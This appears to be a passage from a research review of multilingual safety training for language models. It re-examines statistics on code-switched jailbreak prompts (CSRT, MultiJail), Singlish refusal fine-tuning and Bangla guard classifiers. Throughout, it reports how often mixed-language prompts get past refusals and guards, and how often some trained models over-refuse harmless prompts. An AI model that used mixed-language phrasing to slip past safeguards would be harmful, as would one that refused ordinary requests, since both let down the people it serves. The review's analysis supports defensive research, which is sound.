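Their percentages don't quite fit this assumption, because scoring each reply as 0 or 1 would make every percentage a whole number of prompts out of 315. Only six of the 18 published figures meet this condition, about as many as chance would produce. The Korean refusal score of 71.5%, for example, would be 225.2 prompts. The most likely explanation is that the researchers averaged the judge's partial scores. Yoo, Yang and Lee describe applying a threshold of 0.5 to such scores for CSRT, but the CSCL paper doesn't mention this step.

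For yes-or-no scores, the standard error of the difference between two models is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates and *n* is the number of prompts for each model. For Korean refusal, *p₁* is 0.715, *p₂* is 0.728 and *n* is 315, so the standard error is 0.036. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin of 7 points. The 95% interval for the gain therefore runs from about −5.7 to +8.3 points, so the data fit a moderate loss as well as a useful gain. Partial scores usually vary less than yes-or-no scores with the same average, and Miller notes that this formula tends to be too wide for them. The true margin may be somewhat below 7.

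The same quantities show how large a test would need to be. To detect a true difference of δ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% false-positive rate, each model needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{\delta^2}=\frac{7.84\times 0.402}{0.013^2}\approx 19{,}000$$

prompts. The 1.96 comes from the false-positive rate and the 0.84 from the 80%. That is about 60 times the size of MultiJail. The fall of 3.4 points in attack success on mixed prompts would need about 3,200 prompts per model. With only 315, a gain in Korean refusal would have to be about 10 points before this kind of test could reliably detect it.

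This problem is common in model testing. A 2-point gap between models is often within the noise, even on a benchmark of a few thousand questions, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for comparing evaluation results.

**Pairing the prompts.** The calculation above treats the two models as if they had answered unrelated sets of prompts. In fact they probably answered the same ones, and some requests are easier to refuse than others for any model. A paired test uses this by comparing the two replies to each prompt, so that differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out. Miller's formula for the paired standard error is

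$$\mathrm{SE}_{\mathrm{paired}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2-2\,\mathrm{SE}_1\,\mathrm{SE}_2\,r}$$

where *r* is the correlation between the models' scores across prompts. If *r* were 0.5, the margin on Korean refusal would shrink from 7 points to 5, and the number of prompts needed to detect 1.3 points would halve. Pairing can help much more when two models behave very alike. A 2025 analysis found it several times more powerful than comparing averages, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

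The correlation can't be calculated from the published averages because it requires each model's score on each prompt, which the paper doesn't include.

Even so, if the scores were yes-or-no, a paired comparison could not make the Korean refusal gain statistically significant. In the most favourable case, the curriculum model refused every prompt that the ordinary model refused, plus four more. If each of those four changes were equally likely to go either way, all four would go in the same direction one time in eight, well above the usual threshold of one in 20. Any other pattern with a net gain of four would be weaker evidence. With partial scores, small improvements on many prompts might add up to a significant result.

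On the mixed prompts, attack success falls by about 11 prompts, and whether that is significant is less clear. The fall would be just significant in a paired test if the models differed on 25 prompts, with the curriculum model safer on 18 and less safe on seven. It would just miss significance if they differed on 27, split 19 to eight. Anyone with the two models' replies could quickly settle this by scoring each prompt.

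**Repeating the training.** A paired test would also not measure the variation that comes from training. Two runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models because of chance factors such as the order of the documents. The researchers report one score per model, with no spread across repeated runs. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained small models eight times on each recipe, and on one of their knowledge tests the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe was between 1.6 and 3.3 points. Those models started from scratch. Models that start from the same trained weights, as in CSCL, probably vary less, but a small amount of variation could still produce a difference of 1.3 points.

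### The model before the extra training

The knowledge tables in the CSCL paper include a row for the model before any extra training, but the safety table doesn't, so it's unclear whether either kind of training made the model safer. If the original model would have refused 60% of the Korean prompts, training on ordinary Korean text would account for nearly all of the improvement, with the curriculum adding a little. But if it would have refused 80%, both kinds of training made it refuse less often, and the curriculum did slightly less damage.

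The extra training could have weakened the small model's refusals in English, because the model did lose some of its English ability. Its score on the English MMLU fell from 56.5% to 51.2% after ordinary training and to 52.3% after the curriculum. Developers call this catastrophic forgetting, where new training partly overwrites what a model learned earlier.

It is also unclear whether the original model had any safety training to lose. Alibaba released the Qwen 2 models in two forms, a base model straight from pretraining and an instruction-tuned model for use as an assistant, and only the second had safety training. According to the company's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the instruction-tuned model was fine-tuned on more than 500,000 examples on subjects including safety, then underwent preference training with DPO.

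Yoo, Park and colleagues don't specify which form of the model they used, but they probably started from the base model. Before the extra training, their small model scored 56.5% on MMLU and 58.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and Alibaba lists the same scores for its 1.5-billion-parameter base model.

If so, a refusal score of 82% in English is surprisingly high for a model that nobody had trained to refuse. The model may have picked up the habit from chatbot replies on the web, or the judge may have been lenient, since any reply with a refusal phrase could get full marks. The researchers may also have run the safety test on an instruction-tuned version of the model. In that case, the table measures how well deliberate safety training survived three billion tokens of unrelated text, rather than a habit the model acquired by accident.

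The researchers fine-tuned a related model, Qwen 2.5, on Korean instructions after the curriculum, but tested it on common sense and maths, not on harmful prompts.

### Does alignment between languages carry refusal with it?

Yoo, Park and colleagues attribute their safety results to cross-lingual alignment. A model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, called a representation. If a Korean sentence and its English translation have similar representations, the model should tend to respond to the Korean sentence as it has learned to respond to the English one, including by refusing. Training on mixed sentences might make the two languages' representations more similar, because an English noun appears where the Korean one would go.

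Some of their results fit this account. Before the extra training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 26.7% of exam questions correctly in English but wrongly when the same questions were in Korean. Ordinary training reduced that to 22.4% and the curriculum to 20.6%. The safety results also show the pattern expected from alignment, since on all three measures the curriculum helped most on mixed prompts, less on Korean and least on English. The curriculum model also understood mixed prompts better without complying with more of them. Better Korean comprehension alone might have made it more useful to an attacker.

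But the same pattern would appear if the model had become more familiar with Korean and with mixed text, without any contribution from English. The researchers did not examine the model's representations, so their own evidence for alignment is indirect.

Rooryck and colleagues came closest to replicating CSCL. They took part in BabyLM, a competition to train models on roughly as much text as a child hears, and used 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese. They had a language model translate some words or sentences in place, then trained in the same three phases as CSCL, first on text with translated words, then on text with translated sentences, and finally on unmixed text. The comparison models were trained on the original documents.

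Mixed text brought the model's representations of English and Chinese much closer together. In a test of 997 translated sentences, a sentence's nearest neighbour in the other language was its own translation 61.4% of the time after the curriculum with mixed text, and 5.5% of the time after the same curriculum without it. The alignment lasted through the final, unmixed phase. English and Dutch were already fairly close without mixed text, so mixing helped most between languages with different scripts, as English and Korean have. Replacing words with random foreign words produced no such alignment, so the inserted words have to make sense.

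The mixed-text curriculum had little effect on the models' performance. Models trained on it scored 46.72 on the competition's tests, against 46.36 for models trained on the same curriculum without mixed text, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.016). But models trained on ordinary text in shuffled order scored 46.44, and the mixed-text curriculum's advantage over them was not significant (p = 0.41). Mixed text in shuffled order brought no significant gain either. The models had only about 98 million parameters, and larger ones might make better use of the alignment. None had safety training, and the researchers ran no safety tests. The results support the first half of the explanation, that mixed text brings languages together inside a model, but they also show that this need not change the model's behaviour much.

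Other studies of mixed pretraining have reached conflicting results. Zhijun Wang and colleagues scaled up synthetic mixed text in *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) and reported closer alignment between languages and better benchmark scores across high-, medium- and low-resource languages. This agrees with CSCL's knowledge gains.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, found much less. They invented 2,048 facts, such as one about a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and put them into the pretraining text of English–Arabic models, some facts more often in one language than in the other. They measured how much training on a fact in one language helped a model answer questions about it in the other. A score of 100% would mean that this helped as much as training on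 the fact in the language of the question.

Ordinary pretraining scored 0.9%. Swapping random words for dictionary translations, which is close to the simpler version of CSCL's first phase, raised the score only to 2.2%. Adding a training objective that pushed matching English and Arabic passages towards similar representations gave 2.5%. Rewriting all the Arabic text word by word in English vocabulary, so that the two languages shared tokens, gave 12.6% at best.

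These models learned both languages from scratch, whereas CSCL started from a model that had already finished pretraining, which may explain part of the disagreement. Refusal is also a general habit, so it might transfer between languages more easily than a single fact. Nobody appears to have repeated CSCL's safety test or run the best test of this explanation, which would be to give the ordinary and curriculum models the same English-only safety fine-tuning and compare how often each refuses in Korean.

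## Singlish: safety fine-tuning on naturally mixed text

The Korean–English curriculum included no refusal examples, so it could test only whether better language skill makes a model safer. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) trained models directly to refuse, using posts that Singaporeans had written online. Their best model refused 99.6% of prompts built on toxic Singlish posts, up from 9.3% before training, and only 1.0% of prompts built on harmless ones. This is the closest published experiment to code-switched safety fine-tuning. The researchers tested only Singlish and English and trained no comparison model on standard English, so the experiment shows that refusal training works in Singlish but not that the mixed text made it work.

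### How close Singlish is to code-switching

Lim and colleagues call Singlish an English creole, meaning a language that formed through contact between others (here English, Malay, Tamil and several Chinese languages) and now has its own grammar and vocabulary. One harmless post in their data, about a morning by the bay, includes the phrase "the wave also soft and nice", which uses only English words but omits the "is" that standard English requires.

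Singlish text poses some of the same problems as code-switching for a model trained mostly on standard English. Borrowed words and unfamiliar constructions appear within English sentences, and a harmful meaning can depend on a word that was not in the safety data. The text is also written by people rather than generated by a model. *BanglaShield* (2026), a paper about a safety classifier for Bangla, cites a 2021 study by Santy and colleagues that found synthetic mixed text less useful for training than real mixed text.

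Singlish also differs from code-switching between two separate languages because it has absorbed words from other languages into its own vocabulary. A Singlish speaker who calls someone *kaypoh* ("nosy", from Hokkien) is no more switching into Hokkien than an English speaker who says "restaurant" is switching into French. Singlish is also written mostly in the Latin alphabet, so it contains fewer characters that are unfamiliar to a model than a sentence that alternates between Korean and English.

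English supplies most of Singlish's vocabulary, so refusals learned from English are more likely to carry over. Singlish is probably an easier case than Swahili–English or Korean–English, and a good result on it does not guarantee one for those pairs.

### From forum posts to training examples

The texts come from SGToxicityPrompts, a dataset that Jessica Foo and Shaun Khoo collected from a popular forum on the Singaporean site HardwareZone and from Singapore-based sections of Reddit. Some posts are harmless and others are highly toxic. Judging by the published samples, the toxic ones are mainly insults and slurs, whereas many of the CSRT prompts are requests for help with a crime.

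**Turning posts into prompts.** The researchers wrote 21 instructions to put in front of the forum posts, because a post alone isn't a request. One instruction is "Continue this conversation between two Singaporeans", and another asks the model to play a nosy Singaporean who has overheard colleagues talking. Some discourage refusal by telling the model that it must always reply.

The instructions are mostly in standard English, and only the post is in Singlish. Gupta and colleagues recommend this arrangement for training models on mixed text because it makes the model less likely to misunderstand the task. But it leaves a gap in safety training, because users can also mix languages in the instruction. Zhou and colleagues found that one model's refusal rate depended on which part of the request was in the other language.

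The researchers set out to fine-tune SEA-Lion-v2.1-Instruct, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted to Southeast Asian languages. With some instructions, the model gave toxic replies even to harmless posts. The researchers scored its replies with LionGuard, a classifier for toxic Singlish, and dropped ten of the 21 instructions from the harmless examples but kept all 21 for the toxic ones.

Ten of the 21 instructions appear in training only in front of toxic posts, always with a refusal as the right answer, so the model could learn to refuse whenever it sees one of them. If the researchers used the 21 instructions evenly, nearly half the toxic prompts included one of these ten. If the test prompts went through the same filter, as the paper implies, the model could have this problem and still rarely refuse harmless test prompts. A simple check would be to put the ten instructions in front of harmless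 posts and count the refusals.

For each toxic prompt, GPT-4o wrote a refusal as the good response, using a few examples and a list of harmful Singlish terms. SEA-Lion's reply to the same prompt was the bad response. For harmless prompts, SEA-Lion's reply was the good response, and the researchers did not create a bad one.

Many of the "bad" responses in the training pairs may have been harmless. On the test prompts, LionGuard rated only about half of SEA-Lion's replies to toxic posts as toxic. The researchers describe no step for removing harmless replies. If they kept these replies, they trained the model to prefer refusals over both polite and abusive replies.

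The result is a dataset in two parts:

| Part | Good response | Bad response | Methods that can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts | GPT-4o's refusal | SEA-Lion's reply | Supervised training, DPO, KTO |
| Harmless posts | SEA-Lion's reply | None | Supervised training, KTO |

DPO needs pairs, so it could use only the toxic posts, whereas KTO could use both parts.

### How KTO scores a single response

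The KTO loss for one response is

$$L_{\mathrm{KTO}} = 1 - v, \qquad v=\begin{cases}\sigma\big(\beta\,(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the response is good}\\ \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if it is bad}\end{cases}$$

Here *r* is the logarithm of how many times more probable the response has become since training began. The term *z₀* measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from its frozen starting copy. (The full formula has separate weights for good and bad responses, and Lim and colleagues set both to 1.)

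At the start of training, *r* and *z₀* are both zero, so *v* and the loss are both 0.5. If training doubles the probability of a good response while *z₀* stays near zero, and β is 1, then *r* is log 2, *v* is about 0.67 and the loss falls to about 0.33. Halving the probability of a bad response lowers the loss by the same amount.

Lim and colleagues saw sudden jumps in drift while training with KTO, and traced them to the way the formula subtracts the drift, *z₀*. The size of the training step depends on the slope of σ. For a good response with *r* = 10, that slope is about 0.0066 when the drift is 5 and 0.25 when it is 10. The step is therefore nearly 38 times larger when the model has already drifted further.

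Their variant, KTO-S, gives *z₀* the same sign as *r*, so the step shrinks as the drift grows. KTO-S made training smoother but did not improve the finished model. Applied after supervised training, it left 8.5% of replies toxic and refused 4.1% of harmless prompts, compared with 8.7% and 1.0% for ordinary KTO.

### Supervised training, DPO and KTO compared

The researchers trained each model on 25,000 examples, half safe and half unsafe. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. After training, they tested the models on another 12,500 toxic and 12,500 harmless prompts from SGToxicityPrompts. They used LionGuard to detect toxic replies, and a second classifier along with a search for openings such as "I cannot" to identify refusals.

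All figures in the table are percentages. The last column comes from TOXIGEN, a test outside Singlish.

| Training | Toxic replies to toxic prompts | Refusals of toxic prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts | Toxic replies on TOXIGEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SEA-Lion) | 50.5 | 9.3 | 0.2 | 19.5 |
| Supervised | 9.8 | 98.5 | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| KTO | 5.5 | 76.5 | 3.4 | 9.4 |
| DPO | 7.4 | 92.7 | 69.4 | 6.1 |
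| Supervised, then KTO | 8.7 | 99.6 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 8.1 | 99.4 | 24.0 | 5.5 |
| Supervised, then KTO on toxic prompts only | 8.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 | 4.5 |

Supervised training alone produced most of the improvement. Adding KTO raised refusals of toxic prompts by another 1.1 points and lowered toxic replies by the same amount. The researchers chose the size of the LoRA weights by comparing four settings on these same benchmarks, which may slightly inflate the results, but the settings differed too little to change the conclusions.

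DPO made models refuse far too many harmless prompts. A model trained with DPO alone refused 69.4% of them. Applying DPO after supervised training raised the refusal rate from 1.2% to 24.0%, or from about 150 prompts to 3,000.

Lim and colleagues conclude that KTO beats DPO, but their results suggest that KTO's advantage came from the harmless examples in its training data. When they trained KTO only on the toxic prompts, as they had DPO, it refused 30.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 24.0% for DPO. The researchers could have given DPO harmless examples too by pairing each helpful reply with a refusal labelled as the worse response. A stock refusal takes little effort to write, but the paper doesn't include this experiment.

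*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) found the opposite effect in Hausa, a West African language. After supervised training on the study's "gold" examples alone, a model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO cut this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt. The preference pairs probably taught the model something about harmless prompts.

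DPO also lowered the quality of refusals in Hausa. Reviewers in that study rated 94–95% of them as low quality after DPO, about as poor as before any training, whereas supervised training alone had produced a fair number of good ones. The Singlish experiment could not have detected such a drop because Lim and colleagues counted refusals without rating how well the model wrote them.

### Data needs

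Lim and colleagues recommend KTO for languages with little data because it doesn't need preference pairs, and they describe it as more sample-efficient than DPO. Their experiment tests neither advantage very well. They had pairs for every toxic prompt because GPT-4o could write refusals in bulk, so KTO saved them no work. They also trained every method on the same amount of data, whereas testing sample efficiency would require comparing KTO and DPO at several dataset sizes, such as 1,000, 5,000 and 25,000 examples.

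KTO saves money when a developer already has single responses with labels, such as user ratings. If the developer must create the responses, the saving can disappear. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to generate responses for training in several languages. The responses cost $650 for supervised training and $1,200 for the preference methods, including both DPO and KTO.

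### The 99% reduction in toxicity

In the Singlish paper's table, toxic replies fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. This doesn't support the abstract's claim that the method "reduces Singlish toxicity by 99%", a figure that Lemofouet and colleagues repeat in their review.

The 99% figure appears to refer to SEA-Lion's failures to refuse toxic prompts, which fell from 90.7% before training to 0.4% afterwards, a reduction of more than 99%. But at least 40% of its original replies to toxic prompts were neither refusals nor toxic.

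The remaining 8.7% is also odd, because LionGuard rated more than 1,000 of the 12,500 replies as toxic, although only about 50 (0.4%) contained no refusal. At least 1,000 replies must therefore have counted as both a refusal and toxic. In some, the model may have refused and then produced abuse. In others, it may have quoted the offensive word while declining to use it, since GPT-4o had a list of such words when it wrote the refusals, and LionGuard could well mark such a reply as toxic. Reading a sample of a hundred would settle the question.

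The model trained with KTO alone had the lowest toxicity in the table, at 5.5%, although it refused only 76.5% of toxic prompts. At least 18% of its replies were neither refusals nor toxic. For a chatbot in a Singaporean forum, a harmless reply to a toxic post might be better than a refusal, but a developer who chose between these models by refusal rate would reject this one.

### General ability

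Lim and colleagues also tested four of the models on six general benchmarks in areas such as science, mathematics and following instructions. They report that safety training had a negligible effect, with an average change of −2.9% for supervised training followed by KTO.

That average includes a substantial loss on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. The score fell from 78.7 to 71.9 after supervised training and to 71.5 with KTO added, while the other five scores together rose slightly. The model trained with KTO alone scored 79.9, so the supervised stage seems to have caused the loss. The researchers did not publish general scores for the DPO models.

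The benchmarks are in English, but SEA-Lion is meant to serve Southeast Asian languages, so the results don't show whether the model got worse at Indonesian or Thai.

Qin and colleagues found that such damage can be severe. They trained models on harmful queries in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, with no mixed prompts, then tested them on a multilingual version of the MMLU exam. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

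| Training | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 64.7 |
| Supervised | 17.7 | 59.2 |
| DPO | 41.5 | 65.2 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 65.2 |

After supervised training, Llama scored below what random guessing among four options would give, which suggests that it had stopped giving usable answers to many questions. Qwen's score fell much less, and DPO and KTO did not lower it. Lim and colleagues may have seen smaller losses because of their harmless examples, the gentler LoRA method or their choice of English tests. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which mattered most.

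### TOXIGEN is another English test

The only test outside Singlish used TOXIGEN, a dataset of machine-generated statements about minority groups, some hateful and some harmless. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists the dataset as English. Lim and colleagues used 740 statements from its test set, keeping only those that human raters had clearly judged hateful or harmless. They present the result as evidence that the safety training generalizes.

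Toxic replies fell from 19.5% to 5.9% after supervised training and KTO, which is evidence that the model did not learn to refuse only Singlish slang. The result shows transfer from Singlish to standard English, the easiest direction because Singlish is based on English. The researchers did not test Malay, Tamil or Mandarin, which all influenced Singlish, or any other mixture, such as Tagalog–English.

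Even the improvement on TOXIGEN is hard to interpret on its own, because the paper reports only toxic replies, and a model that refused every statement would score close to zero. The two models with the lowest rates, 4.5% and 5.5%, also refused about a quarter or more of harmless Singlish prompts. The model trained with supervised examples and then KTO did not refuse harmless Singlish prompts this often, but the paper doesn't report how often it refused harmless statements in English.

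### Refusal training without mixed prompts

Testing whether mixed text helps would require comparing it with the same refusals in unmixed text. Lim and colleagues could have had GPT-4o rewrite their posts in standard English, trained a second model on those, and tested both models on Singlish. SEA-Lion had no explicit safety training before this, so almost any refusal data might have produced a large gain.

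Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, provide half of such a comparison, using CSRT's mixed prompts as a test. They translated 100 pairs of safe and unsafe responses to English questions into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, making 700 pairs with the English originals. They did not deliberately mix languages in any pair. The table shows the percentage of CSRT prompts that still succeeded after training.

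| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Supervised | 13.7 | 5.7 |
| DPO | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| KTO | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| MPO | 1.6 | 1.9 |

MPO, the researchers' own method, measures for each prompt how much more likely the model is to produce the safe response than the unsafe one, and moves that gap in each language towards the model's existing gap in English.

On Llama, DPO with 700 unmixed pairs cut successful attacks from 57 prompts to 18. The training questions came from a different dataset than CSRT's, and the pairs included no Italian, Vietnamese, Thai or Javanese, which are four of CSRT's ten languages. Refusal training therefore carried over to mixed prompts without any mixed examples. Supervised training, DPO and KTO did not improve Gemma, which already resisted most of the prompts. The main results don't include how often the models refused harmless mixed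 prompts, so part of Llama's gain may be over-refusal.

CSRT can hardly show whether mixed training data improves on these models. After MPO, only five of its 315 prompts still succeeded against Llama. Even if a model trained on mixed prompts resisted all 315, a paired test would not find the gain significant, because a result this one-sided would occur by chance one time in 16. Reliably detecting a halving of the 5.7% attack success rate after DPO would take about 800 prompts per model.

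### The missing direct experiment

The direct experiment would be to fine-tune a chat model on harmful and benign prompts that switch between two separate languages, then compare it with a model trained on the same prompts unmixed. Nine arXiv searches found no published example. They paired DPO or supervised fine-tuning with terms such as Hinglish (Hindi–English), Taglish (Tagalog–English), Arabizi (Arabic in Latin letters), Korean–English and "code-mixed". The searches did not cover the wider web or the news, so they could have missed a study that a company published on its own site.

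For their review, Lemofouet and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and arXiv, using terms that included "code-switching" and "DPO". Of the training methods they describe, only the one in the Singlish study fine-tuned a chat model's refusals on mixed text. The other methods that used mixed text produced classifiers. Das and colleagues fine-tuned on Indian languages mixed with English, but to teach ordinary tasks such as mathematics.

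The materials for such an experiment now exist. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) released more than a million safety prompts in 44 languages. They made the prompts by removing the harmful phrase from an English request, translating the remaining sentence, and filling the gap with a phrase in the new language. They did not mix languages, but filling the gap in a Korean sentence with an English phrase would produce a mixed prompt with Korean grammar, and filling it with a harmless phrase would produce a matching benign prompt.

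They set aside 500 of the 2,500 original requests, along with every translation and variation of them, so that no version of a test request appears in training. The same split would suit a mixed-language experiment, which could also keep one language pair out of the training data.

### What developers disclose

Developers may already train on mixed-language prompts without saying so. Two further arXiv searches found no 2025 or 2026 model report that mentions such prompts in its safety training, but two searches are too few to rule one out.

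Developers disclose little about languages, as Yong and colleagues' count of system reports showed. Languages other than English made up only 3% of Llama 3's supervised fine-tuning data, according to a Meta report that Lim and colleagues cite. That share covers all kinds of fine-tuning examples, not just refusals, and it doesn't show how many of them mixed languages.

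## Safety classifiers and mixed-language prompts

Researchers have rarely trained chat models on mixed-language safety data, but they have built several guard models for the same problem. A guard model is a separate classifier that labels prompts, replies or both as safe or unsafe. Developers use one to block harmful requests before they reach a chat model. Guard model experiments also train on safety data, but they test whether a model recognizes harm, not whether it would refuse.

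A safety classifier's recognition of harmful prompts is easier to measure than a chat model's refusals. Each test prompt has a label to check the classifier against, but a person or another model has to judge the chat model's reply. *BanglaShield* (October 2026) measured both on the same prompts. The two language models that judged the replies agreed only 48.2% of the time on whether the chat model had complied.

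The labels can be wrong too. For *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked three people to label each prompt or reply in a sample as harmful or safe. Their agreement was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Most guard results are F1 scores, which combine precision *P* (the share of flagged prompts that really are unsafe) and recall *R* (the share of unsafe prompts that the guard flags):

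$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Several of the published tests contain only unsafe prompts. On these tests, precision is always 100%, and a classifier that flagged every prompt would score 100.

### Three written forms of Bangla

People write Bangla in its own script, in Latin letters (romanized), and mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. *BanglaShield* collects 10,245 Bangla prompts from six datasets and labels each as Safe, Offensive, Harmful or Severe. It uses 7,172 for training, 1,024 to choose the best version of the model and 2,049 for testing. Each prompt appears in all three forms, giving 21,516 training prompts.

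Every translation or rewording of a request went into the same part of the split, so no test request appears in the training set in any form. Both sets contain the same language mixtures, so the test set has no unseen languages.

A program made the mixed form in four steps:

1. It chose one language to insert: English for 60% of prompts, Hindi for 25% and Urdu for 15%.
2. A translation model translated the whole prompt into that language.
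3. An alignment tool matched each Bangla word to its counterpart in the translation.
4. The program replaced a random 35–50% of the matched words and left the rest in Bangla order.

On average, the method replaced 40% of the words in a test prompt with English words. It kept Bangla word order but ignored the rest of Bangla grammar, and nobody checked the mixed prompts by hand. The mixed version of one harmless prompt, about how to get help from a seller, ends *seller কাছে কীভাবে for চাইব?* The alignment tool matched the Bangla word for "help" to "for", and "seller" lacks the ending that Bangla requires there.

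The researchers then fine-tuned MuRIL, a small model pretrained on Indian languages, to predict the four labels. They compared this classifier, also called BanglaShield, with three existing guards and with six chat models that they asked to label the prompts. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the four labels.

| | Bangla script | Mixed | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Macro-F1** | | | |
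| Six chat models (mean) | 38.4 | 36.1 | 30.7 |
| BanglaShield | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |
| **Unsafe prompts labelled Safe (%)** | | | |
| Six chat models (mean) | 47.0 | 49.1 | 63.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 |
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 |
| BanglaShield | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Mixing languages hurt the existing systems' performance only slightly, because they already missed many unsafe prompts in ordinary Bangla. Romanization hurt all of them except Llama Guard 3 much more. Llama Guard 3 missed fewer unsafe prompts in Latin letters but also flagged 19.8% of the harmless ones.

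The gap between the trained classifier and the chat models overstates the benefit of training. The labels come from fixed rules, such as one that marks every MultiJail prompt about bullying as Offensive. The classifier trained on thousands of examples labeled by these rules, while the chat models received only the names of the four labels. When the researchers scored only safe versus unsafe, the best chat model, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly classified 76.0% of Bangla-script prompts and 74.5% of mixed-language ones.

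The harmless prompts are also unusually easy. Of the 698 in the test set, 576 are product complaints that a program turned into customer-support requests using a few templates. BanglaShield labelled all of these correctly. Its F1 for the Safe label implies about 17 false alarms, so it wrongly flagged roughly one in seven of the other 122 harmless prompts. The rate is about the same for the mixed form. A bilingual user with an ordinary question would therefore get false alarms more often than the overall scores suggest.

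### Which language, and how much of it

The researchers broke down the effect of mixing by inserted language, but only for the six chat models. The table gives these models' mean macro-F1 on the same prompts before and after mixing.

| Inserted language | Test prompts | Bangla script | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,229 | 38.9 | 36.3 |
| Hindi | 511 | 38.0 | 35.8 |
| Urdu | 309 | 37.0 | 35.2 |

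The loss is about two points in each case. The share of words replaced made little difference either. In all four groups, from under 38% of words replaced to 46% or more, accuracy was 1.5 to 2.0 points lower than in Bangla script. These shares cover a narrow range, so the result doesn't extend to a Bangla sentence with a single English noun, which is probably a more common way to mix the languages.

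### What happens without the mixed form

The most useful experiment on code-switched augmentation would compare a classifier trained on Bangla script and romanized text with one trained on those two plus the mixed form. The researchers didn't run this comparison, but they did train a classifier on each form alone. The table shows macro-F1 on each form of the test set.

| Tested on | Trained on Bangla script | Trained on mixed | Trained on romanized | Trained on all three |
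|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 81.2 | 44.7 | 87.8 |
| Mixed | 76.3 | 85.9 | 34.6 | 88.3 |
| Romanized | 39.4 | 42.9 | 80.2 | 84.4 |

The classifier trained only on the script form scored 76.3 on mixed prompts, and adding romanized and mixed training prompts raised this by 12 points. The mixed prompts probably accounted for most of the gain, since a classifier trained only on romanized prompts did very badly on mixed ones. But the romanized prompts may have helped the classifier with Latin letters, and the classifier trained on all three forms also had three times as many training prompts. Each column is a single training run.

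A classifier trained on mixed-language prompts scored 42.9 on romanized Bangla (Bangla typed in Latin letters), about half the score of one trained on romanized prompts, even though most mixed prompts include English words in Latin letters. Adding only mixed prompts to the training data would leave the classifier nearly as weak as before on romanized Bangla.

### Guards without mixed training data

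Three other guard models did reasonably well on mixed prompts, although their developers describe no step that added such prompts to the training data.

PolyGuard covers 17 languages. Kumar and colleagues trained it on 1.91 million examples: 1.47 million come from an English safety dataset, either in the original or in translation, and 0.43 million come from real conversations with chatbots. Some of those users may have mixed languages, but the paper doesn't report how many did. The 17 languages include six of the ten in CSRT, the 315-prompt code-switching test set, but not Vietnamese, Bengali, Swahili or Javanese.

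The table shows F1 scores on two safety datasets, CSRT and Aegis. PolyGuard Smol has half a billion parameters, and the main version of PolyGuard has 7 billion.

| Guard | CSRT English | CSRT mixed | Aegis English | Aegis translated | Aegis mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 94.1 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| PolyGuard Smol | 94.4 | 84.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 67.4 | 62.2 | 66.9 |

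On Aegis, all three guards did better on mixed prompts than on fully translated ones, probably because the remaining English words help. When CSRT's prompts changed from English to mixed language, the small PolyGuard's performance fell about twice as much as the large one's, so model size matters as well as training data.

In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic test in which each prompt mixes English with only one other language. The mixing is still rough, as in the phrase "de the banque" from a French example. They trained the model on about 30,000 English prompts and a few thousand translations into Russian, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. A second stage added rewrites with local slang and place names, and rewarded the model for correct labels. Neither stage deliberately mixed languages.

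The researchers treated every test prompt as unsafe, so their F1 scores convert directly into the share of prompts each guard caught. For mixed prompts, the conversion is approximate because the published scores are averages over several language pairs.

| Guard | Training languages | Caught, English (%) | Caught, mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | English and four others | 97 | 94 |
| GuardReasoner | English | 91 | 87 |
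| WildGuard | English | 91 | 69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Not disclosed | 68 | 63 |
| Aegis 2.0 | English | 77 | 30 |

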